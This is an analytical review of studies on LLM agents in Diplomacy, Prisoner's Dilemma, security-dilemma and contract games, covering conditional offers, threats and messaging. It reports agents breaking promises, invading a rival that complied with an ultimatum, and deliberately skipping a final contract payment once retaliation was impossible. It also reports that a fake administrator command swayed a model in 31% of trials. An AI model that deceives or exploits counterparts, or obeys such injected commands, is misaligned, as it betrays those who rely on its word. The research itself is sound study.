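A perspective-taking rate counts an acknowledgement of another player's view whether it comes before a fair offer or a trap. Researchers could better distinguish the two by checking whether the recipient ended up better off than if it had refused. They could also replay the turn, show the recipient the sender's private strategy, and see whether it still accepts the deal.

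## What do conditional offers and threats achieve?

In the game that Yao and colleagues annotated, DeepSeek-R1 had a conditional-plan rate of 0.51, while GPT-4-turbo's was only 0.03.

| Model | Conditional-plan rate | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.51 | 42% |
| o1 | 0.36 | 67% |
| o1-preview | 0.15 | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.07 | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 37% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.03 | 44% |

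The top three are all reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. If that training made no difference, they would take the top three places by chance one time in twenty. They may plan further ahead than the other models, or they may follow instructions more closely, since every player's prompt includes an instruction to give conditions.

Conditional plans didn't reliably win agreement. DeepSeek-R1 used them far more often than GPT-4-turbo did, but rivals accepted slightly fewer of its proposals. Frequent use of conditional plans wasn't linked to peace or conflict either, since the two heaviest users were o1, the most peaceful model, and DeepSeek-R1, one of the two most hostile.

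### What an if-then count includes

In the sample turn that Yao and colleagues print, the label covers several kinds of message. Turkey tells Italy that it won't send forces west if Italy keeps its fleets out of the Aegean, which is a promise with an implied threat. Turkey also tells Russia that attacking Austria might be worthwhile if Germany grants Turkey security in the north. This message is conditional too, but it doesn't commit Turkey to anything. Russia tells France it is open to restraint "as long as we remain mutually respectful", a condition so vague that neither side could tell whether the other had met it.

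The annotator judges whether a message uses "conditional thinking/planning". That phrase is broad enough to include a player describing its own fallback plan without asking the recipient for anything, such as "If Italy attacks Trieste, I'll pull back to Vienna." A threat can also be conditional without the word "if", as in "Leave Tyrolia or I'll attack."

Some conditions can't be carried out as written. One of Yao and colleagues' examples is "I'll only demilitarize if you do as well". In Diplomacy, both players submit their orders at the same time, so each has to guess what the other will do or respond a turn later.

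### Why anyone would believe a promise or a threat

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a promise burdens whoever makes it when it succeeds, whereas a threat does so when it fails. If France promises to support England's attack in return for Belgium, and England hands over Belgium, France has to use a unit's turn to help England. If France threatens war instead, it has to fight only if England refuses.

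Promises and threats are hard to believe for different reasons. The receiver of a promise may doubt that the sender will still want to keep it after getting what it asked for, while the receiver of a threat may doubt that the sender would really start a war that would harm the sender too. Schelling added in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat needs an assurance. "Stop or I'll shoot" gives people a reason to stop only if they believe that stopping will prevent the shot.

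When nothing binds the players, the main reason to keep a promise is what the other side might do later. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma makes this precise. It has four payoffs per round:

- T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates.
- R, the reward, goes to each player when both cooperate.
- P, the punishment, goes to each player when both defect.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects.

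Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Let δ be the discount factor, which measures how much the next round counts compared with this one. It can simply be the chance that another round takes place. A player who always cooperates expects R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

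R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δT + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The top of the fraction is what a player gains by defecting once, and the bottom is the gap between the best payoff and the punishment. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. At 0.5, cooperating and defecting both earn 6 points on average.

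Permanent retaliation is the harshest threat in this game. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, is milder. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Robert Axelrod's computer tournament found it particularly effective. But a player can exploit its forgiveness by defecting every other round, which earns 5, 0, 5, 0 instead of 3 every time. To make that unprofitable, δ must be at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 when S is 0. Forgiving players therefore need a longer future together than unforgiving ones to sustain cooperation.

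Tewolde and colleagues also note that players must not know when the game will end. In a known last round, neither player can be punished later for defecting, so both defect. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Duffy and colleagues tell every Diplomacy player what year the game will end. People often cooperate despite a known ending, and models may too, although in theory they have no reason to.

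The threat of retaliation may deter betrayal less in Diplomacy than in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the victim can always retaliate in the next round. A successful attack in Diplomacy can take the victim's supply centres and armies, which may leave that player little ability to retaliate. The other players may still become wary of the attacker.

Leaving is another way to retaliate. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025), agents could quit a match after any round and move on to the next opponent. Agents based on Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most when they met repeatedly and belonged to rival teams. This held even in the first round against an unknown opponent. A third model, Cogito, didn't follow the pattern. Every condition allowed quitting, so the study doesn't show how much the threat of quitting affected cooperation.

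### The ultimatum that Italy obeyed

A player who meets the condition in an offer or threat may gain little by doing so. Playing France, Kimi-K2 offered to move an army to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone if Italy withdrew from Tyrolia and Venice, and threatened to take Munich, Venice and Trieste by 1907 if Italy refused. Italy complied, and France invaded three turns later.

An annotator would correctly label this message a conditional plan, but Italy met the condition and was still invaded. Complying may have delayed the invasion, but we can't tell from one game.

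The offer was also worse for Italy than it looked. In return for withdrawing, Italy would have had a French army in Tuscany, next to its capital, Rome, and only a discussion besides. France could have done everything it specifically offered and still invaded, although its message also described the choice as one between peace and war.

In another of Duffy and colleagues' games, Kimi-K2 played Turkey against OpenAI's o3, which played Russia and demanded Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire. Kimi-K2 agreed, although Turkey could still defend itself. On the next turn, Russia took Constantinople and moved to capture Ankara as well. By autumn 1905, Turkey was about to lose its last foothold, and o3 made one more conditional offer, at no loss to itself. If Turkey disbanded its fleet in Syria, it would get credit for an honourable exit and o3 wouldn't pester it in future games. Kimi-K2 accepted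 and also shared intelligence about Italy.

Italy and Turkey both gave up the positions that would have let them punish a broken promise. A safer deal would have gone in smaller steps. Italy could have withdrawn one army, waited for France to move away from the border, and then withdrawn the other. France could still have cheated, but Italy would have lost less.

### Does meeting the condition make a difference?

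To test whether an agent's conditional offers mean anything, a researcher can compare how often it does the promised act when the other side meets the condition and when it doesn't. Suppose three agents each make 40 offers, and the recipients meet the condition in half of them. These numbers are invented:

| Agent | Did the promised act when the condition was met | Did it anyway when the condition wasn't met | Gap |
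|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 80 points |
| B | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 5 points |
| C | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 5 points |

All three could have the same conditional-plan rate, but only A's offers are conditional in practice. B is generous and would have helped anyway, so its partners gain almost nothing by doing what it asks. C hardly ever does what it offers. The gap between how often an agent helps after its partner complies and how often it helps after its partner refuses isn't enough to distinguish B from C, so a report should give both rates. For a threat, the gap is how much more often the agent attacks after a refusal than after the other side gives in.

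An agent can also pass this test without stating a condition. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's Prisoner's Dilemma, played without messages, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rate was 90 percentage points lower after only its opponent had defected than after both players had cooperated.

In Diplomacy, an Italy that agrees to withdraw may already be weaker than one that refuses, and France might attack it more often for that reason alone. Duffy and colleagues' critical state analysis, which replays one phase of a game 30 to 120 times under changed conditions, could help control for this. A researcher could start from the autumn of Kimi-K2's ultimatum, make Italy comply in half the replays and refuse in the other half, and let each replay run for several turns. If France invaded equally often and equally soon in both halves, its decision to invade did not depend on whether Italy complied.

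### Contracts that nobody enforces

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. Three 2026 models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol, played customers and caterers under 11-week contracts. The customer paid in odd weeks and the caterer delivered in even weeks, but either could stop, and no court or referee enforced the contract.

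To test how well models keep contracts, apart from how they negotiate them, the researchers gave each model 180 ready-made contracts and a programmed partner. Cooperative partners kept the contract until the model broke it, while exploitative partners never paid or delivered anything. The table shows the share of its turns on which each model kept its side before the partner broke the contract (first column, from games with cooperative partners) and after (second column, from games with exploitative partners).

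| Model and role | While the partner complied | After the partner's breach |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, customer | 94% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, customer | 92% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, customer | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, caterer | 85% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, caterer | 96% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, caterer | 88% | 0% |

The gaps range from 72 to 91 points, so these models' behaviour depends on what the other side does. Some of the caterers' gap may be forced, because they start with only $20 or $40 and can't buy ingredients for long without being paid. The customers start with $200, so they stop paying by choice.

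But punishing a cheat is easy, because it saves money. The models did worse at the harder part of a conditional promise, which is paying after the other side has delivered. GPT-5.6-Sol broke the contract first in 90% of its games as a customer, typically by withholding the last payment once it had all the food. That payment is due in week 11, after the final delivery in week 10, so the caterer can no longer retaliate. GPT-5.6-Sol's 83% compliance rate is consistent with skipping one of six payments.

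The models broke easy contracts about as readily as hard ones, so difficulty doesn't explain the breaches. An analysis of their reasoning classified 94% of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56% of caterers', so many of the caterers' breaches were probably mistakes or shortages. The models were also following instructions, because the main prompts simply told them to maximise their own payoff. When Sajja and colleagues added an instruction not to break contracts first, or told the models that they would deal with the partner again, breaches fell to between 3% and 13% of games. With both additions, the caterers earned substantially less than a program that kept its contracts.

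The same study let the models negotiate their own contracts in ordinary language, with any conditions they liked. They reached 159 agreements in 162 negotiations, but left out contingency clauses unless the prompt encouraged them. Such a clause could, for example, deduct money for a missed delivery or end the deal after any breach, which would be a written form of permanent retaliation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models did add these clauses when asked, but the contracts became hardly any more complete or easier to fulfil.

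### Making promises binding

If a promise enforces itself, players don't have to worry that someone will break it in the last round. *CoopEval* compares several ways of making promises enforce themselves, using six models, including some from the Gemini 3 family. In a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma without any of these methods, all the models always defected.

One solution is a contract that moves points between the players. In Tewolde and colleagues' version of the game, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0. Suppose the players sign a contract under which a lone defector must give the other player 2 points. Cooperating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does, so even a selfish player should cooperate.

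Another solution is a mediator that plays on behalf of anyone who asks. It could follow a public rule such as "If both players delegate to me, I cooperate for both. If only one does, I defect for that one." This lets a player carry out "I'll cooperate if you do" even when both choose at the same moment, which Diplomacy messages can't do.

Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation in these experiments. Cooperation from repeated play was less robust and fell drastically when the models faced a variety of partners.

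A contract that pays people to cooperate changes the game's incentives, which *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes may not be feasible in practice. The alternative is to commit players to the actions themselves. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared binding and non-binding versions of the same kind of promise.

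In the game, two players cross a small board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One player has almost only red chips and the other almost only blue ones, so they often need each other's help. Each can promise to supply the chips for some of the other's later steps in return for the same favour. The promiser can later refuse, or may have run out of chips by then.

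Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to deliver on 1% of these promises, Llama 4 Maverick on 13%, GPT-4.1 on 23%, Qwen3-235B on 39%, Llama 4 Scout on 53% and Qwen3-30B on 94%. Each model played against a copy of itself, so these figures don't show how it would treat a different partner. They also don't distinguish bad faith from poor planning. The average of 32% is a little below the betrayal rates in Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy games, but the promises are too different for a close comparison.

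The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a judge model turned the agreement into a short program that transferred the chips automatically once both players had approved it. The players' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. They also made 38% fewer non-binding promises, presumably because they needed them less.

The contract's effect depended on how it was written. In another version, the contract stayed in ordinary language, and the judge reread the whole negotiation each turn to decide whether the contract covered the next move. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both reached the goal in 61% of games with no contract, 79% with the coded contract and 46% with the ordinary-language one.

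The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, and neither kind usually covered enough to get both players home. Players with coded contracts went on to make more deals during the game than players with ordinary-language contracts. When players with ordinary-language contracts turned down a deal, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with coded ones. They seem to have relied on an agreement that didn't cover everything they needed.

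Binding promises also don't remove differences in power. On some boards, one player could finish alone and the other couldn't. The coded contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. But when the players negotiated over points instead of squares, 39% of the contracts on these boards gave points to only one side. Stronger players who used "take it or leave it" came out 7.4 points ahead on average, out of a possible 20. Unlike many threats in Diplomacy, this threat was easy to believe, because a player who can reach the goal alone loses little by walking away.

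## What makes the same model more peaceful or more warlike?

Maxim Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* changes one feature of a simple war game at a time to show how the situation affects the models. Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked in the basic version, but when the experimenter told it exactly how long the game would last, all its games ended in war, even though the payoffs were the same.

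### Four models in a security dilemma

In a security dilemma, each side has a reason to attack because it fears being attacked first. In each period of Chupilkin's game, two agents simultaneously choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. The prompt ranks the outcomes without assigning them points. From best to worst, they are attacking while the other agent does nothing, peace, both attacking, and doing nothing while the other attacks.

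This is the same order as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but an attack ends the game, so the victim can't retaliate. The attacker gives up only the peaceful periods that might have followed.

In one version of the game, a third agent joined. In another, the agents knew that there would be exactly ten periods. In a third, they could post public messages. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games of each version against copies of themselves, or 320 games in all. Chupilkin reports each model's overall war rate and how much each change moved it, which is enough to work out the rest:

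| Model | Basic game | Three agents | Known last period | Public messages | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 96.3% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% | 75.0% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 32.5% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% | 72.2% |

GPT-5 and Sonnet may behave differently in the basic game partly because the prompt doesn't specify whether results add up from one period to the next. GPT-5 reasoned that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", which makes sense if only one result counts, while Sonnet weighed an attack against "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes", which makes sense if results accumulate. Giving the agents points and a rule for adding them would show how much of the difference remains.

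Knowing which period was the last had the largest effect. Every version of the game ended after ten periods, so the only change was that the agents now knew this. Agents reasoned backwards from the last period to the first in 27.3% of their private notes, compared with 1.2% in the basic game. Of the 80 wars, 60 began in period 1.

Agents became more aggressive when a third agent was added to the game. The share of agents that attacked rose from 49% to 62%, and the war rate rose from 65% to 81.3%. Some increase in war was likely even without more aggression, because there was one more agent who might attack. But if each agent had attacked as often as in the basic game, independently of the others, the war rate would have risen only to about 71%. Sonnet, which had been completely peaceful in the basic game, went to war in six of its 20 games with three agents.

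### Did the messages prevent the wars?

In the message version, 33 of the 34 wars began in period 1. Agents could see only messages from earlier periods, so none had read a message when they chose their first move. This casts doubt on Chupilkin's conclusion that communication reduces conflict by letting agents signal their intentions and reciprocate.

First-period wars fell from 51 of 80 basic games to 33 of 80 games with messages. This drop of 22.5 percentage points equals the drop in the overall war rate. After period 1, there was one war among the 29 remaining basic games and one among the 47 remaining games with messages. Reading messages could have prevented few wars, because games that were peaceful in the first period almost always stayed peaceful even without messages.

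Something else must have made the agents more peaceful before their first move. They may have expected a channel to make peace easier to keep. The description of the channel may have suggested that the game was about cooperation. Or an agent about to post a peaceful pledge may have chosen a move to match it.

The paper includes only the prompt for the basic game, so readers can't check how the prompt for the message version described messaging. Under the printed prompt, agents give an action, a message and a reason, in that order, even though nobody else sees the message in the basic game. If the message version kept that order, the agents wrote their action before their pledge, although a model that reasons before answering could have planned both together.

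Chupilkin describes a GPT-5 agent meeting a peace proposal with "I'm attacking now", as if it had read the proposal. This seems to be a counterexample, but the log would look the same if both messages had been written in the same period.

He also notes that the remaining wars were more one-sided. Only one agent attacked in 27 of the 34 wars with messages, compared with 25 of the 52 in the basic game. He infers from this that messages are especially good at preventing mutual first strikes. But less frequent attacks would explain much of the shift, because two attacks are then less likely to coincide. If the agents in each pair had acted independently, about 22 of the 34 wars would have been one-sided, and chance could account for the other five.

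The experiment tested messages only between two agents that didn't know when the game would end, so it can't show whether talk would calm three agents, or agents that know when the game ends. The channel was also public, whereas in Diplomacy two players can privately plan an attack on a third.

### What the models wrote

Chupilkin sorted the public messages by recurring phrases and found that each model had its own style. GPT-5 argued openly for attacking in 48.6% of its messages and proposed rules in 29.2%, which the other models almost never did. In one game it promised never to attack without first announcing "ATTACK NEXT ROUND". In another, an agent proposed giving a turn's notice "so we both attack together".

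Nothing enforces a rule like that. An agent that attacks without warning gets the best result and ends the game, while one that warns honestly can expect to be attacked too, and gets the third-best result.

Sonnet wrote about trust and partnership in 37.0% of its messages and argued for attacking in 0.2%. Gemini appealed to shared gains in 35.9% of its messages, appealed to trust in 25.5% and argued for attacking in 9.1%. GPT-5 Mini mostly sent short, formulaic messages that didn't fit any category. Its most distinctive messages, 10.8% of its total, made a pledge and then asked, "Will you do the same?"

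These percentages depend heavily on how long the games lasted. A peaceful game produces 20 messages, while a game with a war in period 1 produces only two. GPT-5 had two peaceful games in this version, which would supply more than half of its messages, so its rule-making messages may come mostly from those two games. Sonnet's warm messages also depended on peace lasting. It could celebrate "ten periods of perfect cooperation" at the end only because nobody had attacked.

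### Messages that agents read before they move

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari's *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* avoids the timing problem. In every round, including the first, both agents write one short sentence, then read each other's, and then move. The paper also prints its prompts in full.

Four small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, played four two-player games of ten rounds each:

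- the Prisoner's Dilemma
- Snowdrift, in which mutual defection is the worst result for both
- Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation is best for both but risky
- Harmony, in which cooperating is always the better choice

The prompts presented each game either neutrally or as a story about rival firms, environmental policy, close friends, colleagues or nations. There were 100 games for each combination, with and without messages, for a total of 19,200 games.

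The main measure is how often an agent changes its action from one round to the next. Averaged over all the combinations, messages cut this from 63.8% to 18.9%. An agent that attacks every time would also score as perfectly steady, so the cooperation rates say more about peace and conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both changed:

| Model | Changes of action, without → with messages | Cooperation, without → with messages |
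|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.2% → 13.1% | 43.7% → 90.5% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 95.2% → 23.6% | 48.3% → 75.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.0% → 21.5% | 71.8% → 82.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 52.3% → 35.5% | 70.5% → 79.8% |

Without messages, most Qwen and Granite agents switched action every round, even in Harmony, where switching makes no sense. An agent that does this cooperates about half the time, whatever its attitude to the other player. With messages, the agents stopped alternating and mostly settled on cooperation. Gemma and Falcon alternated much less, so their gains of around ten points are a better guide to how messages affect a model that plays more normally.

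The story around the game mattered too. Messages made agents steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, and less steady in five. All five involved stories about friends or colleagues, with Gemma or Falcon playing games in which they already cooperated most of the time. That left little room for messages to make them steadier, but it doesn't explain why messages made them less steady.

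Lorè and colleagues then tested whether the content of a message mattered. They took decisions from recorded games, changed only the latest message, and calculated how likely the model was to switch. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the expected rate of switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. A few unrelated facts, such as "The sky is blue", lowered it by 7.4 points. Presenting the same facts as a message from the partner raised it by 8.2 points, perhaps because a partner who sends irrelevant facts seems unpredictable.

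Granite, by contrast, showed no clear response to its partner's latest message, even though messages had cut its switching by 73.5 points over whole games. That reduction must have come from something else, such as earlier messages, the agent's own words or the more cooperative history that had built up by then. This makes it more plausible that something other than reading messages calmed the agents in Chupilkin's game.

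Besides adding a channel, the prompt for agents with messages also includes a long passage telling them to read critically, use messages to raise their own score and avoid revealing their moves. To separate the effects, a researcher could give agents the same description of a channel but deliver only blank messages. If these agents were still more peaceful than agents without a channel, the messages themselves would not be responsible.

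### Deadlines and delays

In Payne's nuclear crisis games, GPT-5.2 switched from restraint to aggression under a deadline, which also changed its results. It won none of its open-ended games against the other models but 75% of those with a deadline, while Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100% to 33%.

That fits with the effect of a known last period in the security dilemma, but the evidence is weaker. For GPT-5.2, the percentages come from only four open-ended games and eight with deadlines, and the deadline games involved different crises. A resource dispute with a deadline may provoke more aggression than a test of an alliance for reasons unrelated to the deadline.

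*SODE* (2026), a study of social dynamics among agents, found that prompts stressing the long term made Qwen cooperate more and wait longer before defecting. The effect was weaker and less consistent in Llama.

Slow replies can also matter. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026), two agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma with delayed messages. As the delay grew, agents built on several models began to exploit their partner's slow responses without being told to.

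### Instructions and opponents

Prompts can make a model much less passive. Duffy and colleagues found that Mistral-Small wasted many Diplomacy turns by ordering its units to hold, or stay in place, so they rewrote the instructions three times. The first rewrite told the model to support its own attacks before its allies' moves. The second called nearly every hold "a wasted turn", and the third included the line "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE" and described the model's units as conquistadors.

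| Instructions | Share of orders to hold |
|---|---|
| Original | 58.9% |
| Mild encouragement to attack | 45.8% |
| Encouragement to take risks | 40.8% |
| Openly aggressive | 24.1% |

Under the last version, 66.1% of Mistral-Small's orders were moves. Not all of these were attacks, since a unit can also move into an empty province or towards an ally. The new prompts also gave more examples of support orders, so part of the change could come from the prompts making the rules clearer. These figures count only orders, so they don't show whether Mistral-Small's messages became more hostile.

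A stronger opponent may make a model more submissive. When Kimi-K2 played France, it bullied Italy, which was played by a weaker model, but when it played Turkey, it gave in to Russia, played by o3. Duffy and colleagues suggest that Kimi-K2 adjusts its behavior to its opponent's strength.

The opponents could explain the difference, but the two games also involved different countries in very different positions. France was already dominant when it made its threats, whereas Turkey had a powerful Russia at its border. A weak player has good reason to be polite to a strong neighbour, whichever model controls that neighbour. Swapping the opponents while keeping the position fixed would separate the two explanations.

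Duffy and colleagues fixed the position in a test of persuasion. Every other power started out regarding Turkey as an enemy, and different models played Turkey and tried to win the others over in one negotiation phase. Mistral-Small played all the other powers. The researchers ran 20 trials for each method of persuasion and counted a success whenever a power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy.

Lies and sincere apologies worked noticeably better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness at improving Mistral-Small's stated opinion of Turkey, although lies succeeded only 11% of the time. A fake administrator's command to obey Turkey succeeded 31% of the time, so the model could become friendlier because it mistook an enemy's message for an instruction. Even after stating a better opinion of Turkey, it might still have attacked on the next turn.

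### Language, personality and units

The effect of messages can depend on the language agents use. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick played the Prisoner's Dilemma in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. Messages made Llama more cooperative in Arabic and in most English games, but less cooperative in Vietnamese. They made GPT-4o slightly less cooperative in all three languages.

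Even with messages, Llama was more cooperative in Vietnamese than in the other languages. Its cooperation may have had more room to fall in Vietnamese. The GPT-4o result is harder to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that communication fosters cooperation in this game.

Talking can also hinder players who want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. In a game where two players choose between options such as football and ballet, GPT-4o gradually learned to coordinate over ten silent rounds, but improved much less when the players could exchange messages.

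Newer models are sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma by the same factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. In theory this should change nothing, like switching from pounds to pence. Five models played 10,000 games against copies of themselves in five languages, without exchanging messages. Each agent's prompt included either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish".

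| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation across payoff scales | Effect of "cooperative" instead of "selfish", two smallest scales | Same effect, larger scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27% to 91% | −44 points | −30 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% to 68% | −14 points | +2 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% to 87% | −46 points | +22 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% to 49% | −91 points | −68 points |
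| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% to 45% | −22 points | +21 points |

Telling Qwen3 to be cooperative made it cooperate far less at every penalty scale, and the same was true of Grok. Han and colleagues do not determine the cause. The models may have misread the numbers, which are penalties to keep low. At the original scale, each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets 10.

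If a model reads those penalties as points to collect, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0), but both players do better if both defect than if both cooperate. A selfish agent would then choose the move that the researchers count as cooperation, and a cooperative agent would choose the one they count as defection, which is the pattern in the table. The Arabic and Chinese prompts told the agents to maximise a reward, an error carried over from earlier materials.

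This explanation is untested, but asking the models which results they prefer would be an easy way to check it. Until someone does, we can't rule out that the cooperation rates partly measure reading comprehension.

Some changes in wording make little or no difference. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) compared "Now make your decision" with "Please make your decision now". The change moved the players' results towards the best joint outcome by 0.007, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.014.

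### Does fairness make agents cooperate?

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, argue that a sense of fairness leads agents to cooperate when they expect to meet again. Their agents run on Gemini Pro. In one of their games, two agents each choose a quantity *x*, and the payoff per unit falls as the total rises:

payoff = *x* × (15 − total quantity)

If each agent cares only about itself, both choose 5 and each earns 25. If both choose only 3.75, each earns about 28. In one run, both agents started at 5. Agent 1 dropped to 4 in the second round, Agent 2 followed, and by the fifth round both had reached 3.75.

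To describe this, Yao, Chen and Zhang suppose that an agent maximises its own payoff, plus θ times the other's payoff, minus a penalty for any difference between their quantities. When both agents choose the same quantity, the formula gives

*x* = 15 ÷ (3 + θ)

When θ is 0, the agents ignore each other's payoffs and choose 5. When θ is 1, they value each other's payoffs as much as their own and choose 3.75. The run therefore looks like θ rising from 0 to 1.

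The formula describes the moves well, but it doesn't show that fairness caused them. A purely self-interested agent could also hold back for a few rounds to get its partner to do the same. When the researchers made the partner raise its quantity in round 6, the agent went back to 5. They read this as punishment for unequal treatment, but 5 is also where the agent had started. In the last round, when there were no later rounds to influence, the agent made the purely selfish choice.

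The instructions also accounted for much of the difference in behaviour. Agents played selfishly when a prompt told them to maximise their payoff for the current round. The printed cooperative prompt, from a game about bidding for a shared resource, explains that everyone gains if all the agents lower their bids. It then tells the agent to signal cooperation with a low bid, match its opponent's low bid and punish exploitation, so an agent that follows this advice is cooperating because the prompt explained how.

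In games with more than two agents, cooperation broke down when the agents could see only the total, even though they needed only the total to calculate their own payoffs. Yao, Chen and Zhang take this as more evidence of fairness. It could equally mean that an agent can't match or punish a rival whose moves it can't see.

### How much is the model and how much the situation?

In Chupilkin's games, about 45% of the variation in war rates was between models and 34% between versions of the game. The remaining 21% came from models responding differently to the same change. (These shares come from the 16 combinations of model and version in the table of war rates.)

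The split depends on which situations the researcher chooses. Excluding the version with a known last period, which pushed every model to 100%, raises the models' share to 74% and lowers the versions' share to 18%. Testing mostly mild changes would therefore suggest that temperament matters most, and testing mostly drastic changes would suggest the opposite.

The models' ranking by war rate changed much less between versions than the rates themselves. GPT-5 was the most warlike, or tied for most warlike, in every version, followed by Gemini, GPT-5 Mini and Sonnet. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) similarly found that changing the length of a collaboration task from 20 rounds to 10 or 30 mostly left the order of the models unchanged, although o3 completed about five times as many tasks in 30 rounds as in 10.

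That stability has limits. In Han and colleagues' games, most of the variation came from which model was playing and how each model responded to each language. But the models often reacted to the payoff scale in opposite directions. Grok would rank as the least cooperative of the five models at one scale and the most cooperative at another, although the game is mathematically the same.

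## Does sociable talk win games?

In Diplomacy, sociable talk seems to affect results less than planning and position do. It may matter more in games without a board, where players can do little except persuade one another. Training agents to win will reinforce whichever way of talking helps them win.

### The same game with and without messages

Yao and colleagues ran matching games with and without negotiation. In their four-agent games, the tested model played Russia and three other agents played two powers each. Each model played one game with negotiation and one without. The peace-to-conflict ratios in the table come from a separate game in which all six models negotiated.

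| Model | Supply centres without messages | Supply centres with messages | Peace-to-conflict ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 | 10 | 9.26 |
| o1-preview | 15 | 11 | 2.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 16 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 7 | 8 | 2.76 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 17 | 3.16 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 | 0.83 |

The model with the most peaceful messages lost the most centres and the one with the least peaceful messages gained the most, but the models in between don't follow that pattern. Haiku also had no centres to lose. Conditional plans don't explain the results either, since DeepSeek-R1 made the most and ended with the same number of centres, while GPT-4-turbo made the fewest and gained one.

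One pair of games per model is very little evidence. Duffy and colleagues scored each of a model's 20 games by adding the years survived, the centres held at the end and a bonus for winning early. The margin of error they give for o3 implies that its score in a single game typically differed from its average by about 7 points. If centres varied that much in Yao and colleagues' games, a model could easily hold seven fewer centres in one game than in another by chance.

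o1's decline is harder to dismiss, because it happened with every number of agents that Yao and colleagues tried. The table shows supply centres without and then with messages.

| Agents in the game | o1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 27 → 15 | 22 → 18 | 16 → 15 |
| Three | 20 → 10 | 15 → 18 | 6 → 13 |
| Four | 17 → 10 | 15 → 17 | 7 → 8 |
| Five | 15 → 4 | 1 → 6 | 0 → 1 |

Without messages, o1 finished with more centres than GPT-4o in every setting. With messages, it finished with fewer in every setting.

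### Why did o1 do worse?

Yao and colleagues suggest that intense social interaction disrupts planning in otherwise capable models. o1 may instead have planned well but held back because it had promised peace. The prompt for choosing moves begins with an instruction to remember the agreements, promises and threats from the talks.

o1's orders give some support to the second explanation. Across the four settings, attacks made up 31% of its moves without messages and 17% with them. The share hardly changed for GPT-4o (27% and 29%) or GPT-4-turbo (21% and 22%). o1's attacks also succeeded more often when it could negotiate, 80% of the time compared with 52%. If its planning had broken down, more of its attacks would probably have failed. But a confused player might also attempt only the easiest attacks, which would raise its success rate too.

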